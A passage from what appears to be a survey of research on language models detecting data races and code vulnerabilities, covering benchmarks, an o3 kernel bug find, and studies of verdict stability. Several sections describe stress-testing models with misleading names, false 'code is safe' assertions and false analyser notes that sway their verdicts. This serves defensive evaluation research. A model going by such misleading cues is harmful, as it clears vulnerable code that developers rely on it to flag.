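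The processor can also affect what a concurrent program does. Jain and Purandare note in *Assessing Large Language Models in Comprehending and Verifying Concurrent Programs* (2025) that modern systems widely use relaxed memory models, under which one thread may see another's writes late or in a different order. This permits outcomes that no interleaving of the threads' steps could produce.

### From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.7 on small programs

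In 2023, Chen and colleagues compared language models with Intel Inspector, a dynamic tool, on 198 small C and C++ programs from the test suite DataRaceBench. (This is a different team from the Chen and colleagues who fine-tuned Qwen3-8B.) About half of the programs contained a data race. GPT-4 had an F1 score of 0.757 with its best prompt, compared with 0.762 for Inspector. The team concluded that traditional tools were still ahead.

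GPT-4 found 78 races and raised 28 false alarms, while Inspector found 88 and raised 44. GPT-4 was right on 74% of the programs and Inspector on 72%, but F1 again favoured the method that flagged more programs.

GPT-4 did much worse when it also had to name the variables involved and say where they were. It got only 14 of the 100 races right (F1 0.193). The longer request may explain part of the drop, because it cut the number of races GPT-3.5 flagged from 66 to 35 when added to its prompt. Even so, GPT-4 probably reached many of its correct verdicts without identifying the actual race.

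Newer models do far better on yes-or-no verdicts. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* also tested its 14 models on 100 C programs from a competition for verification tools, half of which contain a data race. Each model read each whole program with the comments removed and judged it four times without extended reasoning. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Races found | Race-free programs cleared | Recall minus false positive rate |
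|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5% | 99.5% | 96.0 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.5% | 98.0% | 91.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.5% | 92.0% | 88.5 points |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 89.5% | 99.0% | 88.5 points |
| Mistral Large 3 | 54.5% | 96.5% | 51.0 points |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 37.0% | 97.0% | 34.0 points |

These results suggest that a model can find some data races just by reading code. Thirteen of the 14 models found a larger share of the data races than of the memory-safety violations.

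The test is much easier than judging a function from a real project, though. Each file is a complete program of under 400 lines, so the model can see every thread and every lock. The prompt also defines a data race, which is the only bug the model has to look for. Length seems to matter even among these short programs, since Opus found only 78% of the violations of all kinds in programs of 101 to 200 lines, compared with 92% overall. The programs are also public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

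### One hundred runs of o3 on the Linux kernel

Real code provides a better test of the claim. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, security researcher Sean Heelan describes experiments from 2025 with ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He gave OpenAI's o3 the source code and a description of ksmbd, and told it to look for use-after-free bugs and to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. The model had no tools and could not run anything.

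Heelan started with a use-after-free bug he had already found, and gave o3 the roughly 3,300 lines of code needed to understand it. In 100 runs, o3 found the bug 8 times, reported no bug 66 times and raised a false alarm 28 times. (These counts add up to 102, so at least one is slightly off.) Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the bug in 3 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none.

A single run therefore had an 8% chance of finding the bug, and only about 22% of the reports were correct. Repeating the run raises the chance of finding the bug but doesn't make the reports more accurate. Ten runs would have about a 57% chance of finding the bug at least once, and would produce about three false alarms.

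He then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, covering all the commands that ksmbd handles. o3 found the known bug in only 1 of 100 runs, but it also reported a bug that Heelan had not known about. When a user logs off, one thread frees the user's record while a thread serving another connection may still be using it, which is the same pattern as `show` and `clear`. The bug was real, and its entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-37899*, links to the kernel's fixes.

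So a model can find a race condition in a large real program just by reading the code, but it was far from reliable. Heelan put the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50, and he could recognise the correct report because he knew the code well.

Heelan had proposed to fix the first bug by marking the record as gone right after releasing it, as `clear` does. After reading o3's report, he realised that another thread could still use the record between the two steps. Some of o3's earlier reports had pointed this out, while others had proposed the same flawed fix.

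### Letting the model run the program

*REINS* (Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang, 2026) combines reading code with running it. The system records which threads touch which variables during a few ordinary runs. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then reads the relevant code, guesses at a harmful order of events, and writes it as a short list of constraints. A scheduler, which controls when each thread runs, tries to force that order. If this doesn't trigger a bug, the agent revises the guess or drops it.

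The system triggered 769 of 1,500 bugs planted in 75 programs, slightly more than the 731 triggered by the best conventional tool, which is much less expensive. The results were more telling when Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the system. On five versions of a video encoder with 100 planted bugs in total, the full system found 68. It found 56 when the agent could not study the source code, and 41 when it could study the code but had no records of ordinary runs. Without those records, many of its guesses concerned code that never ran with the given input.

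Even with the full system, only 17.6% of the investigations it launched triggered a bug, so if it had reported its suspicions directly, most would have been false alarms or at least unconfirmed. All the tools also ran each program with a single input, and some of the planted bugs need different data to appear.

The system also found six new bugs in two Mozilla projects, and the developers have confirmed and fixed three of them. One of the three is a race condition in SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine. A thread computes a value while holding a lock but stores it only after releasing the lock, when the value may be out of date.

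Models can also help after a tool has found a crash. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) reports about 200 distinct crashes in the Linux kernel found with the help of language models. One came from a race condition in the networking code (CVE-2026-31419). An automated testing tool triggered the crash, but the cause was not obvious from its report. An agent read the report, suspected a race and confirmed it.

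Race conditions are also hard to reproduce. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested whether agents could reproduce 100 known kernel vulnerabilities. The agents reproduced more than half, but had particular trouble with race conditions and with bugs that depend on when memory is used, such as use-after-free. A team that rejects every report it cannot reproduce would therefore risk dismissing real race conditions.

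### Proving that a race exists

Mizzle, a system by Moine and colleagues, confirms reported bugs by proof instead of by reproducing them. For each bug, a language model has to write a proof that some particular order of steps leads the program into a faulty state. Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, then verifies every step. The proof is valid however rarely that order occurs in practice. If Rocq accepts it, the bug is real, provided that the mathematical description of the programming language is accurate and the program was translated correctly.

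In July 2026, Moine and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 on the same 34 programs that they had given to ThreadSanitizer. The programs were DataRaceBench examples rewritten in OCaml, each 4 to 44 lines long. Claude proved the race in every program in all three attempts, at an average cost of $0.43.

That perfect score is weak evidence of how reliable Claude's verdicts are, because the prompt stated that every program was faulty and the test included no safe programs. It does show that a race is easy to prove once someone suspects it, at least in very short programs. A missing proof doesn't show that code is safe. Mizzle also can't handle bugs that depend on relaxed memory models. It can't handle use-after-free bugs like the one in `show` and `clear` either, because OCaml programs don't release memory by hand.

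Moine and colleagues also had an agent search for unknown bugs in Saturn, an OCaml library of data structures that threads can share. The agent found and proved two. In one, a function that counts the items in a table can return the wrong number if other threads are adding and removing items at the same time. The error appeared in only about 1 in 20,000 runs of a script written to provoke it.

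## How wording, hints and sampling change the verdict

Renaming the buffer in `greet` from `buf` to `text` doesn't change what the program does, so it shouldn't change a model's verdict. A verdict is stable if it stays the same when nothing relevant to security has changed, for example when someone repeats the question, rewords it or reformats the code.

A model that calls every function vulnerable gives stable verdicts but is wrong about every safe function. Instability is a separate problem because it makes the model's score depend partly on details unrelated to the code's security.

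### Ten answers to the same question

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah, Han and colleagues, 2023) presented SecLLMHolmes, an early systematic test of stability that contains 228 pieces of C and Python code. For the repetition test, five models judged each of four functions (two vulnerable ones and their repaired versions) ten times with each of six prompts. The temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, was 0.2.

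All ten answers were right in 71 of the 120 combinations of model, prompt and function, all ten were wrong in 33, and the answers were mixed in 16. Each of the five models gave mixed answers for at least two combinations.

A common remedy is to ask the model several times and keep the majority answer. In the 16 mixed cases, a majority vote over the ten runs would have been right in 10, wrong in 4 and tied in 2. In the 33 cases where the model was always wrong, the majority answer would have been wrong too.

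If each run has probability q of being right and the runs are independent, the majority of three runs is right with probability 3q² − 2q³.

| Chance that one run is right | Majority of 3 runs is right | Majority of 9 runs is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | over 99% |
| 70% | 78% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 22% | 10% |
| 8% | 2% | under 0.1% |

Voting makes the model's more frequent answer more likely to win. This helps when the model is usually right and its errors are random, but if it is consistently biased toward the wrong answer, more runs make the wrong verdict more likely. The last row uses o3's chance per run of finding Heelan's known kernel bug. A majority vote would almost never have reported that bug, so anyone looking for bugs that the model rarely finds has to check every report, including those that appear only once.

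Most of the models that Cichoń and Dmitruk tested were consistently biased towards giving both versions of a function the same answer, and taking the majority of three runs, as they did, can't remove that bias. Random variation affects a score less than a single verdict, because it partly averages out. When they kept only one of the three runs, chosen at random, pair-correct typically varied by 0.4 to 1.1 points on 1,000 pairs.

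Setting the temperature to zero makes a model's answers more repeatable but not necessarily correct. On one of the harder C examples in SecLLMHolmes, GPT-3.5 was wrong in all ten runs at temperature zero and right in eight of ten at 1.0. Across all the models, Ullah and colleagues found no general gain from a higher temperature.

GPT-4 gave mixed answers even at temperature zero, and its answers also depended on the role the prompt assigned. In ten runs per prompt on the vulnerable C function from the repetition test, it found the flaw zero times with no role, eight times as a "helpful assistant" and twice as a "security expert". One function is too few to show which role is best, but the results show that changing one line of the prompt can reverse the usual answer.

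### Renamed variables and other harmless edits

Ullah and colleagues also made 84 variants of 12 of their C and Python code samples through small edits, such as renaming a function, inserting blank space or adding code that never runs. With its best prompt without worked examples, GPT-4 misjudged 12 variants whose originals it had judged correctly. With its best prompt that included worked examples, it made no such errors. Some of the 12 errors may be ordinary variation between runs, because GPT-4 did not always give the same verdict on unchanged code.

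Names that suggest an answer had a larger effect. When the researchers renamed unsafe functions `non_vulnerable`, the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama, given a plain prompt, lost 9 of its 12 correct verdicts. Google's two PaLM 2 models lost 8 and 9, GPT-3.5 lost one and GPT-4 lost none. GPT-4 had more trouble with familiar library functions. The researchers added a function that normally makes input safe to nine vulnerable examples, but used it in a way that didn't fix the flaw. Even with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 lost its correct verdict on five of the nine. The models also tended to flag safe uses of C's `strcat`, which is known for being unsafe, and to clear unsafe uses of `strncat`, which is considered safer.

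Newer models seem less sensitive to the names in the code. Johnson and colleagues renamed the variables, methods and classes in the OWASP Benchmark and retested the models.

| Model | Precision, original | Precision, renamed | Recall, original | Recall, renamed | F1, original | F1, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| o3-mini | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
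| GPT-5-mini | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Deepcoder (14B) | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Results for OpenAI's three reasoning models changed little. GPT-4o's F1 fell by only five points, but if it was tested on the full suite, its false positive rate rose from about 74% to about 94%. These totals can't show how many individual verdicts changed, because opposite changes cancel out. In *SoK* (2025), renaming affected every detector tested, and accuracy on unchanged code did not predict which models would withstand it.

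Less sensitivity to names has not made models better at judging repaired code. Cichoń and Dmitruk ran their seven API models on 33 pairs from SecLLMHolmes. GPT-5.2 got 6% of them right, Claude Opus 4.8 got 15% and the small Qwen3-8B got 24%. The gap between GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-8B is only six pairs. The task was also harder than in 2023, because their prompts, unlike the original ones, did not name the type of flaw to look for.

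A model's explanation can also change while its verdict stays the same. *Beyond True or False* includes 100 hand-checked code transformations that preserve a program's behaviour, so researchers can compare both the model's reasoning and its verdict before and after each change.

### Source text and syntax trees

A syntax tree represents a program by its structure. In the tree for `greet`, the call to `strcpy` is one node, with the buffer and the name attached as arguments. The tree contains the same program as the source text but is much longer when written out. Chen and colleagues, who fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, pruned their trees, but the pruned trees were still four times as long as the source.

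Two small models judged the same 2,740 Java cases, presented both as text and as trees. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B flagged 76% of the safe cases as vulnerable when given text and 99.9% when given trees, while Llama 3.1 8B flagged nearly everything in both formats.

After fine-tuning on about 3,100 C and C++ examples in text form, the effect reversed. Qwen3-8B flagged 87% of the safe cases when they were shown as text and 58% when they were shown as trees. Changing only the format removed 427 of its 1,147 false alarms on text. Llama's false alarm rate fell from 98% with text to 90.5% with trees. In the same experiment on Python code, Qwen3-8B's false alarm rate with trees was 55%.

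Chen and colleagues' explanation is that fine-tuning on text had taught the models to react to particular names and phrases, which are harder to recognise in a tree. This fits the large drop in false alarms, but the tree format also lowers recall, so part of the effect may be that the model flags less code overall. Fine-tuning on trees did not help, as those models flagged at least 97% of the safe code as vulnerable.

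### Telling the model that the code is safe

A prompt can also contain an opinion about the code. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, measured the effect with 247 vulnerable files and 250 repaired ones in C, PHP and JavaScript. Their five versions of the prompt gave the same instructions, but one was neutral, two suggested or asserted that the file had a vulnerability, and two suggested or asserted that it didn't. The versions that made an assertion named the type of flaw.

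The table compares the neutral prompt with one that strongly asserts the code is free of that type of flaw. The last two columns show recall minus the false positive rate, calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral | Repaired files flagged, neutral | Vulnerable files flagged, "safe" | Repaired files flagged, "safe" | Difference, neutral | Difference, "safe" |
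|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 96.8% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% | 5.2% | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 95.2% | 53.8% | 49.2% | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 92.8% | 79.4% | 66.4% | 2.7 | 13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 95.7% | 75.5% | 54.9% | 1.7 | 20.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.0% | 88.8% | 71.2% | 7.7 | 17.6 |

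One sentence made GPT-4o-mini go from flagging almost everything to flagging almost nothing, and its verdicts were about equally uninformative in both cases. Opus changed least, but it still missed more than twice as many vulnerable files as before.

The false assurance unexpectedly helped Sonnet and Opus tell vulnerable files from repaired ones, because it removed more alarms on the repaired files. The alarms they dropped on vulnerable files also seem to have been mostly for the wrong reason. Alexopoulos and colleagues compared each explanation with the actual fix and found that the share of correct explanations rose from 42.4% to 58.5% for Sonnet and from 54.0% to 61.5% for Opus. Multiplying these shares by the detection rates gives the share of vulnerable files whose flaw the model correctly explained. It rose from about 41% with the neutral prompt to about 44% with the assurance for Sonnet,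 and from about 52% to 55% for Opus.

This is not a reason to tell a model that code is safe, since GPT-4o-mini explained only 8 of the 247 flaws correctly under that prompt. The measured false positive rates are also somewhat too high, because about a quarter of the alarms in a hand-checked sample of 240 on repaired files pointed to a different, real bug.

Suggesting that the code was vulnerable had little effect on five of the six models, which already flagged nearly everything. For the sixth, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weak suggestion cut the detection rate from 68% to 44%, but a strong assertion raised it to 83%.

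### True and false notes from a static analyser

A bare assertion gives the model nothing to check. A static analyser's output does, because it refers to particular lines. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied how models handle such output. They wrote a small analyser for C and C++ that lists a function's risky operations, the checks that protect each one and what remains unprotected. They then gave models the same PrimeVul functions with different notes, in six conditions:

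- no notes
- all the true notes
- only the true notes about the operations that the fix concerned
- only true notes about other operations
- on vulnerable functions, false assurances that the missing check exists
- on repaired functions, false alarms that the added check is missing

A false assurance about the first version of `greet` would be that an earlier line checks the length of the name, and a false alarm about the repaired version would be that nothing limits that length before the copy. A careful reader can refute both by reading only the function.

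Showing all the true notes raised accuracy by only about two points for the two models tested, which could be chance. Liu and Gao measured the effect of false notes by comparing them with true notes about the same operations. DeepSeek's `deepseek-chat` found 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. On repaired functions, however, false alarms raised its accuracy from 67% to 79%, apparently because they made the model look for the check, which it then found.

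Accuracy alone can hide such effects, because a model that flags almost everything has little room to flag more. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

- assurance shift = share of vulnerable functions cleared with false assurances − share cleared with true notes
- alarm shift = share of repaired functions flagged with false alarms − share flagged with true notes
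- asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

For `deepseek-chat` the two shifts are about +0.11 and −0.12, an asymmetry of about 0.23. The researchers developed this measure on four model configurations, then fixed their hypothesis and tested it on seven new models. The average asymmetry was 0.16, with a 95% interval of 0.10 to 0.24, and it was positive for six of the seven. False assurances lowered the share of vulnerabilities found by 19 points for both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Kimi K2.6, the exception, flagged most functions regardless of the notes.

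The models seem able to verify assurances but often don't. In its ordinary answers, `deepseek-chat` disputed 80% of the false alarms and 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it in a separate request to verify each claim against the code, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. The two kinds of claim are not equally hard to refute, though, because a model can refute an alarm by finding a check in the code, but to refute an assurance it must establish that there is no check.

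Rewording the prompt did not reliably correct for false assurances. Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised `deepseek-chat`'s accuracy under false ones from 64% to 82% on the functions the researchers had used to choose this wording. On other functions, accuracy rose from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. A separate checking step worked better. The model first compared each note with the code, and the final prompt listed the claims that the code contradicted. On 300 unseen pairs, this raised accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. For Alibaba's `qwen-plus`, the gain was half as large and could be chance.

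The notes in this study were deliberately false, and a real analyser's mistakes may be harder to spot. The results still suggest that a tool's claim that something is safe needs more checking than its warnings do. The task given to the model also affects its answer. When Johnson and colleagues had GPT-4o explain warnings from a static analyser, its explanations implied a real flaw even where the warning was false. They had asked it to explain the vulnerability, without asking whether there was one.

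### Output limits and reading the verdict

Cutting a model's reply short or reading it differently can also change its score without changing its answer. Cichoń and Dmitruk measured both effects. GPT-5.2 left out the verdict line in 19.3% of its replies at a limit of 1,024 tokens, but in only 0.6% at 4,096. DeepSeek-R1 still left it out in 11% of replies at 4,096 tokens, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached even the 32,768-token limit in 10%. So no single limit suits every model, and a tight one mainly penalises models that reason at length.

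In the one direct comparison, which used 90 pairs, raising GPT-5.2's limit from 1,024 to 32,768 tokens increased pair-correct by only 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.2 to +6.7. Ninety pairs are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

Using a second language model instead of a program to read the verdicts changed pair-correct by a median of 0.1 points across 68 models. Individual models changed by −11 to +17 points, a range about as large as the gap between the best and worst of the seven API models on any one set of pairs. The largest change came from a modified version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, which labeled both versions vulnerable in its verdict line in 99% of pairs. The analysis below that line often reached a different conclusion, so the judges agreed with the line in about two thirds of the replies. Pair-correct was 0.6% when a program read the line and 16% to 18% when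 a judge read the analysis.

The choice of judge also affects scores. One of the three open judges often misclassified "not vulnerable" verdicts as "vulnerable", mostly on repaired functions. Using this judge lowered GPT-5.2's pair-correct score from 11.1% to 6.4% and the scores of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 models by 6 to 11 points. The other two judges lowered the Qwen scores by at most 3 points.
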